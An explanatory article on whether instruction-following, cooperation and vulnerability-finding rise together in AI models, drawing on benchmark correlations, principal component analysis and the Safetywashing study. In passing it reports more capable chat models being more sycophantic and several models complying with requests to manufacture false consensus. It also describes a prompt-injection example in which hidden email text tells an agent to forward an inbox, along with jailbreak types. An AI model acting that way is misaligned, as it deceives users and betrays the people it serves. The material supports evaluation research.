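# Do instruction-following, cooperation and vulnerability-finding improve together in AI models?

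## The three properties and what it means for them to be coupled

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, read web pages, edit files or message other agents. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models every few months, and each release changes many things at once. A new model may follow instructions more closely than the old one, treat other agents differently and find more security flaws in software, and the same training can cause all three changes.

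Whether these changes have to occur together matters partly because a company may want a dependable programming assistant that isn't also skilled at breaking into computer systems. Regulators have also started to consider what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The European Union's code of practice for AI has developers examine both, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

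Two properties are coupled when a change in one comes with a predictable change in the other. They are separable when a developer can deliberately change one without changing the other. Two properties can be both coupled and separable. For example, they could rise together in every model on the market simply because nobody had tried to raise one alone.

### Ability and tendency

Most tests of AI systems measure ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition from philosophy that says a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Whether the system does try depends on its tendencies, which the research literature calls propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find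 the most productive arrangement and still produce worse ones because it favours one gender or age group.

Ability and tendency also relate to success in different ways. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success climbs along an S-shaped curve as ability grows:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the climb. More ability never hurts. For a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one (and rescale the result so that it peaks at 1):

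P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

For a tendency, θ is its strength, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. The paper's example is a choice between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious agent takes the sure $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, though both can calculate the averages correctly. Similarly, more cooperation is an improvement only up to a point, which depends on the situation.

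Researchers have less practice at measuring tendencies than at measuring abilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test questions for 28 tendencies, including cooperativeness. One language model wrote the questions. It also divided each tendency into a seven-level scale and labelled each question with the range of levels for which a given answer is right. A second model, which did not see the labels, identified the exact range for 30.5 per cent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. This agreement is fairly loose, and it concerns only the questions, not where any AI system falls on the scale.

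### Instruction-following, cooperation, vulnerability-finding and robustness

Instruction-following means doing what the legitimate user or operator asked, within the limits they stated. (The operator is the business that builds a product on the model.) Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and a file in the project contains an instruction to leave the database settings alone. An agent that follows instructions repairs the test without changing those settings. An agent's authorised scope is the set of systems and actions that its instructions permit.

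Early tests of instruction-following were simple. IFEval, as described in *IH-Benchmark* (2026), automatically checks whether an answer has the required format, length or keywords. A working agent has a more complicated task because it must follow rules from the operator's standing instructions, tool descriptions, project files and the user over many steps. *Harness-IF* (2026) scores 256 distinct rules across 60 coding jobs, and judges each rule separately because a finished job does not show which rules the agent followed along the way.

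An agent can break a rule because it lacks the skill to follow it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides instruction-following into three stages: finding the instructions, working out which still apply after higher-ranking ones have overridden the rest, and producing a response that obeys them. A model that overlooks a line in a long project file has failed at the first stage. If it reads the line, ranks it correctly and disobeys it anyway, the problem is one of tendency rather than skill. A model can also follow an instruction and still get the answer wrong, for example by naming the wrong city when asked for a capital in one word. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) therefore scores instruction-following and correctness separately.

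Cooperation here means a tendency to act for the joint benefit of a group. For example, if three agents are working through a company's list of software faults and one finds the cause of several, it cooperates by writing up the cause so that the other two don't have to search for it. This tendency is distinct from the skills that cooperation requires. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) groups those skills into understanding other agents, communication, commitment and institutions, and warns that some of them are close to the skills of coercion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats cooperative dispositions separately, and suggests that developers might change the training data to reduce vengefulness, for example.

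An agent may be disposed to help and write such a muddled note that nobody can use it. The opposite confusion is harder to catch. An agent too poor at strategy to see that betrayal pays will look cooperative, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns of false reassurance from exactly this. (In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut try to tell the two kinds of failure apart by experiment.)

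Cooperation also needs to be distinguished from related traits. Romero and colleagues define cooperativeness as a preference for joint outcomes and competitiveness as a preference for relative advantage, and they treat these as separate scales because a player in a team sport can be high on both. Cooperativeness also differs from generosity. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither does. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* points out that an agent that always cooperates in such games is open to exploitation, and that few people would deploy it. Obedience can even conflict with cooperation. For example, a purchasing agent told to get the lowest price may follow that order exactly and wreck a deal that would have suited everyone.

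Vulnerability-finding is discovering flaws in software. For example, an agent reviewing an online shop's code might notice that customers can lower their bill by ordering a negative quantity of one item along with the items they want. Turning such a flaw into a working attack is a further skill called exploit development. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests this skill on its own by starting from known vulnerabilities.

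*SWE-Test* (2026) describes vulnerability-finding as a composite ability. The agent has to understand source code, infer what inputs a program accepts, construct inputs, run them and adjust its approach based on the results. Good programmers also do nearly all of this, which is a reason to expect some coupling with coding skill before looking at any data.

Tests usually instruct the model to look for flaws, which makes it easy to overlook whether the model tends to look for them unprompted. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of 132 flaws in the logic of business software, instructs agents to look for such flaws and specifies their authorised scope. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 23 per cent overall, but that score doesn't show whether the model would start probing for flaws during an ordinary repair job. Such scores are also only approximate measures of ability. Nobody knows how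 many flaws a real program contains, so the share found from a fixed list is, as *SWE-Test* notes, a biased measure.

Robustness is a slightly different kind of property, since it concerns how well the intended behaviour holds when someone tries to make the model deviate. Suppose an agent is sorting a person's email, and one message contains hidden text telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A robust agent keeps sorting. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection, and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists it among the risks that set AI apart from other software. The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants. A low rate can have two causes. The model may recognise the planted text and disregard it, or it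 may be willing to obey the text but not skilled enough to carry out the theft, in which case a more skilled successor would be less safe.

Pressure can also come from the person giving the instructions. In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) tested seven models on ten scenarios from public deliberation, such as preserving dissenting views. Under subtle pressure to leave things out, the models' help with manipulation rose by 1.17 points on a five-point scale and their preservation of dissent fell by 1.67. When bluntly told to produce a false consensus, some models refused or redirected the request and several others complied. This was a pilot study with only ten scenarios, so the exact sizes may not hold up, but the models' behavior changed under pressure while their skills stayed the same.

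### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect, and the weakest, comes from scoring many models on two tests and checking whether those that do well on one also do well on the other. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores fall along a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) to +1 (a perfect rising line). The Spearman correlation measures how closely the models' rankings on the two tests agree, so it doesn't matter whether the top model wins by one point or by thirty. When one test is a safety benchmark and the other is a general capability score, the Spearman correlation is called the capabilities correlation. Researchers can extract the general capability score from many benchmarks by principal component analysis.

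If models that follow instructions well also find many vulnerabilities, the reason may simply be that both abilities rise with general capability. A partial correlation controls for capability. One predicts each model's instruction-following from its capability, does the same for its vulnerability-finding, and then correlates the differences between the actual and predicted values. Roughly, this measures whether the better instruction-followers among equally capable models also find more vulnerabilities.

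The result depends on which variables one controls for. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) uses hypothetical medical examples to show that an association can shrink, grow or change sign when one controls for another variable. If training raises both properties by raising capability, controlling for capability removes the coupling one was looking for. The partial correlation can then be near zero even though a developer who trains a more capable model will still get more of both.

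Correlations across existing models can show which properties go together, and so help to predict one score from another, but they can't show what happens when a developer changes a model. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) describe the same problem in people, using the example of speed and accuracy. People who answer faster than others also tend to answer more accurately, yet any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes. To learn how a person changes, researchers have to measure the same person repeatedly, as *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* argues.

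The nearest equivalent for AI is to follow one developer's successive models. This is better evidence, because the company, many of its methods and probably much of its data stay roughly the same from one release to the next. But the developer has usually changed the model's size, data and several stages of training together, so a drop in cooperation that coincides with a rise in coding skill may have nothing to do with the coding. The series are also short, often three or four models, and any two things that drift over time will correlate even if they are unrelated.

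Experiments come closest to answering the causal question. Researchers change one property of a model, through training or other means, and measure the others before and after. Ideally, they also measure a copy that received the same amount of unrelated training. Sometimes the change requires only a prompt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, for example, prompted models from six families to be more or less risk-averse, among other tendencies, and measured the effect on their answers. An experiment establishes a result only for the model and method tested, and a result on a small model may not carry over to a large one. One clean success at changing a property alone shows that the properties are separable, at least in that model, but repeated failures don't show that they are inseparable, because a better method might exist.

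### An invented example with two developers

The following scores are invented. Two developers, A and B, have each released three models.

| Developer | Model | Capability | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 40 | 70 |
| A | second | 50 | 68 |
| A | third | 60 | 66 |
| B | first | 60 | 90 |
| B | second | 70 | 88 |
| B | third | 80 | 86 |

Across all six models, the average capability is 60 and the average cooperation is 78. Multiplying each model's deviation from the capability average by its deviation from the cooperation average, then adding the products, gives 520. The squared deviations add up to 1,000 for capability and 616 for cooperation, so the Pearson correlation is 520 / √(1,000 × 616), or +0.66. The Spearman correlation is also positive but lower, at +0.41. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that more capable models cooperate more.

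Within each developer, however, cooperation drops by two points for every ten points of capability, and the correlation is −1. A partial correlation that holds the developer fixed is also −1. The positive pooled correlation comes entirely from the gap between the developers, since B's models are on average 20 points more capable and 20 points more cooperative than A's. At a capability of 60, A's model scores 66 on cooperation and B's scores 90. A pooled correlation can thus reflect who built the models. Someone who used it to forecast A's next model, at a capability of 70, would expect cooperation to rise, but based on A's earlier models, it should fall to 64.

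Real models show a comparable, though less tidy, pattern. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The developer's identity explained more of the variation in cooperation than model size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while at Google it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. The OpenAI comparison mixes two size classes, Mini and the smaller Nano, but cooperation also fell among the Mini models alone, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, but it played only against scripted opponents. Affonso suspects that the developers' training methods explain the differences, but acknowledges that observational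 data cannot identify the cause. Identifying it would require changing one part of a model's training and having that model play the games again.

For any such case, we should ask both whether the properties move together and whether a developer could have changed one without the others, because answering one question does not settle the other.

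## The common factor in benchmark scores

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. A new model usually beats its predecessor on most of them, whether they test programming, chemistry or reading charts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how its benchmarks rank models and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks from the same field (0.79). So if instruction-following and vulnerability-finding improve together from one model to the next, that may not reflect a special link between them, because scores on nearly every pair of benchmarks rise together.

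### Principal component analysis on a small table

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a table of scores with as few numbers per model as possible. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Coding | Science | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Q | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| R | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| S | 70 | 65 | 60 |

To put the benchmarks on a common scale, one subtracts each column's average (50 in all three) and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The correlation between columns is 0.91 for coding and science, 0.91 for science and vision, and 0.67 for coding and vision.

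One then looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The squared weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always give more variance. If R is the table of correlations and v the list of weights, the solution satisfies

Rv = λv

where λ is the variance of the weighted sum. The solution with the largest λ is the first principal component. In the example its weights are 0.56 for coding, 0.61 for science and 0.56 for vision, and λ is 2.67. Each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total is 3 and the first component holds 2.67/3 of it, or 89 per cent. The four models score −1.90, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.90 on this component, which is a sensible ranking of their general strength.

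The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. It weights coding at +0.71, vision at −0.71 and science at zero, and accounts for the remaining 11 per cent of the variance. P, the weakest model in the table, and S, the strongest, both score high on it because they do ten points better at coding than at vision, whereas Q and R do ten points worse. If one company had made P and S, this component would reflect that company's practices.

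Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers often run a parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same shape and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones. The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of benchmarks. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, that share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.72 would give 86 per cent, so a high share isn't very impressive when there are only a few benchmarks.

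### A general component and a Claude component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied PCA to the scores behind Epoch's capability index, which condenses 39 benchmarks into one number per model. It included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that scores high on this component therefore does well on most of the benchmarks.

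The second component only just stood out from random data. It gave positive weights to benchmarks where a model carries out office tasks or operates a computer, and negative weights to video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. As in Affonso's games, scores differed by developer in a way that general ability doesn't explain.

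Most models had no scores on many of the tests, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This may make the table look more one-dimensional than it is, because a filled-in score tends to follow the existing pattern.

Other analyses also find one large component, though its size varies. In Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it accounted for 90 per cent of the variance across 19 models on five benchmarks. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for models released from September 2024 onwards. The fall could reflect growing specialisation, but the later group contains only four models.

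### One ability, or many that developers pay for separately

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

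Both worlds can produce the same table. Suppose that in the deep world model i has a general ability g_i, and benchmark j depends on it with strength w_j:

score_ij = w_j × g_i

In the contingent world, the score depends on a separate skill s_ij, which the developer built through work on that skill alone:

score_ij = w_j × s_ij

A developer might have separate teams for coding, science and vision, and raise all three budgets each year. Its models' skills would then rise together, so s_ij would be about the same for every j, and the two formulas would give the same scores. PCA uses only the scores, so it would find one large component with positive weights in either case.

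Psychologists have had a version of this argument for over a century. As Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would arise if different tests drew on overlapping sets of many small processes. Krakauer points out that for language models, the overlap could come from training data, since developers train on much the same internet text.

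The worlds differ in what would have happened if a developer had worked on only one skill. In the deep world, a company that trained a model to follow instructions better would also get a better vulnerability-finder, even if it didn't want one. In the contingent world, the company could improve instruction-following alone, so the two skills would be separable even though they are correlated across existing models.

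Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and didn't invest comparably in advanced mathematics, and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would make little sense if general ability were all that mattered. But training on those tasks might also improve performance elsewhere, so the spending isn't conclusive evidence.

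A better test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer had trained for. If models' scores on it still followed the general component, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects a selection effect, since benchmarks tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them. A training experiment would be a more direct test.

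### Adjusting for release date

Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will tend to correlate if the models tested were released over several years. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to measure how much of the common factor comes from this trend.

The data came from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all the tests itself under the same conditions. The main sample had 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks, where an entry is one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu used factor analysis, a relative of PCA that leaves out the variance peculiar to a single benchmark and divides up only the variance that benchmarks share, called common variance. The first of three factors held 74.5 per cent of it. (Parallel analysis supported only one factor, but with only one the share would be 100 per cent by definition.)

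Zhu then controlled for release date d as a partial correlation would, by fitting a straight line to the scores on each benchmark:

z_j = β_0j + β_1j × d + r_j

Repeating the factor analysis on r_j, the part of each score that the date doesn't predict, reduced the first factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6 per cent.

The 95 per cent interval on that drop, calculated by randomly redrawing the sample of models many times, runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points. At the ends of that interval, the first factor's share would rise slightly to about 80 per cent or fall to about 42 per cent. The best single estimate is still a moderate drop, but the data are consistent with release date contributing anything from none to over two-fifths of the first factor's dominance. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the common factor shrinks after adjusting for date.

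Zhu had specified in advance that a drop of at least 15 points would count as confirmation, so the result missed by a tenth of a point. The miss means little because, as Zhu acknowledges, the threshold rested on a misreading of Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that had made a similar adjustment for model size. The drop was 24.1 points when each model counted once rather than once per reasoning setting, and 16.5 points among 58 entries with known training compute. These analyses also show a drop, but they reuse many of the same models, so they aren't independent confirmation.

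The study's results on release date are firmer. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor's scores, and parallel analysis still found exactly one factor after adjusting for it. The common factor therefore probably reflects more than newer models scoring higher. This doesn't establish the deep world, though, because among models released in the same month, a developer with more money can still improve every skill more. Adjusting for date also removes real progress along with the trend. Zhu says that such strong correlations fit one capability just as well as several that improve together.

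One of the twelve benchmarks, IFBench, tests instruction-following. After the date adjustment, it grouped with GPQA Diamond and had almost no connection to the factor that covered long command-line tasks. A separate grouping of the benchmarks, without the adjustment, also set IFBench apart from most of the others. Perhaps following instructions in a single answer and working as an agent are slightly different abilities. This is only a hint, since it depends on the three-factor solution that parallel analysis didn't support. None of the twelve benchmarks tests cooperation or vulnerability-finding.

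### How coding and science scores rise together

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) examines how much scores on one benchmark rise with scores on another at each company. It uses results from 34 models from ten companies on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. The scores correlate at +0.72. On average, a model that scores ten points higher in coding scores about five points higher in science.

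Amin says that capabilities "cooperate" whenever their correlation is above zero, meaning that their scores tend to rise together. The term doesn't refer to agents helping each other, which neither benchmark measures.

The paper also fits a separate line for each company, relating science scores to coding scores. At Google, each extra point in coding comes with 1.15 extra points in science, and at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with only 0.23. Amin treats this slope as a measure of how good a company's training recipe is. But the Google slope is based on five models and depends heavily on one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was weak in science. Without that model, the slope drops to 0.57, close to the average for all companies.

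The paper is a preprint by a single author, Amin, who ran no tests and took most scores from the companies' own announcements. At least one score appears to be wrong. Amin lists DeepSeek-V3 at 75.9 on GPQA Diamond, but *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Aydin, Karaarslan and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 59.1 and gives 75.9 as its score on a different test, MMLU-Pro. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also ranks the model just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, whereas Amin has it 16.5 points ahead.

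One score among 34 can't change the overall correlation much, but DeepSeek had only four models in the sample, and the lower score reduces the correlation among them from 0.93 to 0.69. The lower score also undermines the paper's account of a steady shift at DeepSeek from science towards coding. That account uses each model's distance above or below the line for all companies, which goes from +11.2 to +8.0, +2.2 and −4.7 over four releases. With 59.1 in place of 75.9, the second value becomes −8.8 and the decline is no longer steady.

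Amin doesn't adjust for release date either. The correlations within companies are higher than the overall one, and Amin interprets this as a sign of each company's recipe. But a company's models improve on most tests over time, which should produce high correlations within companies in both the deep and the contingent world.

The paper briefly covers instruction-following, using four models' scores on IFEval. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, scored 87.5 per cent, below a boundary of 90.9 that Amin calculates from its science score. Amin suggests that this model is entering a phase in which reasoning and instruction-following trade off. Showing that one ability falls as the other rises would take scores from at least two releases, so a single low score isn't enough. Amin also predicts that science and IFEval scores will correlate at above +0.6 across at least eight leading models by December 2026,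 which is hard to reconcile with a general trade-off between them.

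## Safety benchmarks compared with general capability

If scores on nearly all ability tests rise together, scores on tests of behaviour may rise with them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this by comparing models' general capability with their scores on benchmarks that researchers and companies present as tests of safety, on subjects such as honesty, bias and resistance to attack. They worried that a company could train a bigger model, see its honesty score rise because the model knew more facts, and announce progress on safety. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

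### Calculating a capabilities correlation

The method starts with a table B that holds the scores of m models on b ability benchmarks, one row per model. After rescaling the columns, the researchers find PC₁, the weights of the first principal component, and use each model's weighted sum as its capability score:

capability score_i = (B · PC₁)_i

Finally, the same models take a safety benchmark, and the researchers compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores:

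capabilities correlation = corr_models(capability score, safety score)

Ren and colleagues reversed safety scores where necessary so that a higher score always means safer. For example, they used the share of attacks that failed. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models tended to look safer.

The analysis covered 26 chat models, which are trained for conversation, and separately 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text. The ability benchmarks were twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first component accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance among the chat models and 78.3 per cent among the base models.

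The paper gives correlations as percentages, so 78.7 per cent means +0.787. For comparison, the ability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average among the chat models, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40 per cent as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation, chat models |
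|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | quality of replies in a conversation, as another model judges it | +78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | which of two replies users prefer | +62.1% |
| IFEval | following simple, checkable instructions | +57.8% |
| RuLES Basic | keeping to a stated rule | +41.6% |
| RuLES Red Team | keeping to a rule when the user tries to get round it | +16.1% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | +82.2% |
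| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are common tests of alignment with human preferences, and their scores correlate with general capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. This isn't very surprising, since people prefer correct answers. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is inclined, and not just able, to do what its user wants.

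Strict instruction-following is less closely correlated with capability. RuLES tests whether models keep to rules in 14 scenarios. Its correlation with capability is 41.6 per cent in the basic version, 23.5 per cent when unrelated requests might lead the model to break a rule, and 16.1 per cent when the user tries to trick it. With 26 models, the correlation between two unrelated measures has a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the last two figures are hard to distinguish from zero. Among base models, IFEval's correlation with capability was only 16.6 per cent. Capability apparently matters much more for following instructions after developers have trained models to follow them.

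The researchers also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used to train each model. Where no figure was public, they estimated it as 6 × training tokens × parameters. (Tokens are the word fragments in the training text, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model.) The results were similar. MT-Bench, for example, had a correlation of 79.8 per cent. This check is useful because the computing estimate doesn't depend on which ability benchmarks were chosen.

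### Moral knowledge and moral tendencies

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise that something is wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model does when it has a reason to behave badly. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that this difference explains why the benchmarks' correlations with capability have different signs: moral knowledge rises with capability, but good tendencies don't. If this distinction between ability and tendency held in general, one could tell from a benchmark's description whether scaling up would improve the score.

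They warn that distinctions of this kind "should never be relied upon or taken seriously" without measurement, and their own results show why. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has ambiguous questions, where the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so, and disambiguated questions, where the passage does contain it. The capabilities correlation is −37.3 per cent for the ambiguous questions and +76.8 per cent for the disambiguated ones, although someone reading a summary of the benchmark would probably class both as tests of bias. Even within ETHICS, which tests only moral knowledge, the correlation ranges from 38.8 per cent for questions about duties to 75.0 per cent for questions about well-being.

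Ren and colleagues describe the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low, which is a bit misleading. The sycophancy correlation of −66.8 per cent is strong but in the undesirable direction, since the more capable chat models were more sycophantic. A negative correlation links sycophancy to capability as closely as a positive one of the same size. The MACHIAVELLI correlation is less meaningful than it looks because scores barely differed between models, and a rank correlation can be sizeable even when the differences are too small to matter.

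### Attacks and hazardous knowledge

For robustness benchmarks, the capabilities correlation depends on the kind of attack. ANLI consists of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and its correlation is 81.5 per cent. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to ordinary language tasks, and its correlation is 65.5 per cent. The correlation for the same tasks without these changes is 61.7 per cent, so the changes made little difference.

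Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get a model to help with something it should refuse. The correlation between general capability and resistance to jailbreaks was −31.4 per cent for those written by people, −42.8 per cent for those written by another language model, and −28.4 per cent for those an algorithm made by adding a string of characters to the request. The difference from ANLI makes sense, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes on trick questions but may give a more usable answer when a jailbreak gets it to comply.

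Among base models, the three jailbreak correlations were much more negative, at −79.2, −78.7 and −61.5 per cent. Base models have usually not been trained to refuse requests, so how much harmful help they give depends largely on their ability. Most of the chat models were further-trained versions of the base models, so comparing the two groups is nearly a before-and-after comparison. The training differed between companies and changed much besides refusals, but the comparison suggests that a strong correlation between two properties can weaken when developers start to work on one of them.

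Hazardous knowledge was strongly correlated with general capability. The WMDP benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its safety score is the reverse of its accuracy, so a model that knows less scores higher. The score's capabilities correlations were −87.5 per cent for biology, −81.1 per cent for chemistry and −86.0 per cent for cybersecurity. WMDP doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw in a real program. The paper's appendix includes a security test closer to that skill, the exploit tasks of CyberSecEval 2, with a correlation of −50.3 per cent. However, the table labels the measure a vulnerability detection rate without indicating whether the researchers reversed it, so the direction of the relationship is unclear.

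These figures also allow a rough estimate for instruction-following and cybersecurity knowledge. IFEval correlates with capability at +0.578, and WMDP's cybersecurity accuracy at +0.86. If capability were the only link between them, they would correlate with each other at about 0.578 × 0.86, or +0.50. Ren and colleagues don't report the actual correlation, and the two figures are compatible with anything from

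0.50 − √((1 − 0.578²)(1 − 0.86²)) ≈ +0.08

to about +0.91, which one gets by adding the square root instead. So the two probably rose together in these models, but whether they have any link beyond capability is left open.

### How the choice of measure affects the correlation

Sometimes a safety score follows capability because capability is part of the formula. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its success: when it is 70 per cent confident, it should be right 70 per cent of the time. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If c is the model's confidence and p the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

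Brier score = average of (c − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

Only the first term measures calibration. The second gets smaller as a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 80 per cent confident and is right 95 per cent of the time is worse calibrated, but has a much better Brier score of 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07.

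In the chat models, Brier score performance had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used a measure based only on the Brier score's first term, the correlation was 20.1 per cent. The models and questions were the same, so the strong correlation came from the choice of measure.

The format of a test can have a similar effect. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks to see which pairs rank models alike. Two benchmarks agreed more if they shared a scoring format or were meant to measure the same concept, but format was the stronger predictor (a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped the formats into only two categories, tests graded by a language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer helped to predict agreement.

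A shared answer format may explain some of the earlier results. ETHICS scores may rise with capability partly because the model picks from fixed answers, as it does in most of the twelve ability tests. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the sycophancy test also has the model choose between answers, and its scores have a strong negative correlation with capability.

On the main question, Desai and colleagues mostly support the 2024 findings with a larger and newer sample. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with ability was strongly negative. The overall pattern held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. They also found that models that refused more harmful requests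 tended to refuse more harmless ones.

A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can also depend on how the same answers are scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether each of 571 records of an agent's actions is unsafe. Specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless, had a correlation of only +0.16 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Balanced accuracy, which averages specificity with the share of unsafe records that the model catches, had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU.

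The benchmark's official measure, F1, had a correlation of +0.76. F1 combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and it gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

With π at 0.527, that comes to 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

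### Small panels and false couplings

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of them it completes. Earlier, with only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which would fit a trade-off in which a model cautious enough to refuse harmful tasks also sees danger in harmless records. Specificity's correlation with MMLU also changed as models were added. It was much higher at first, at 0.85 among the first nine models.

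Correlations this large are common in small samples even when nothing connects the two measures. For n models and two unrelated measures, the Spearman correlation averages zero, but it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of

1/√(n − 1)

When two measures are unrelated, the rank correlation between them has a standard deviation of 0.58 for four models, 0.41 for seven, 0.24 for 18 and 0.16 for 40. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways on the second measure, and eight of those orderings give a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. With seven models, about 27 per cent of orderings give at least 0.5 in either direction. Wang and colleagues found nearly the same rate in real scores. They drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the groups reached 0.5.

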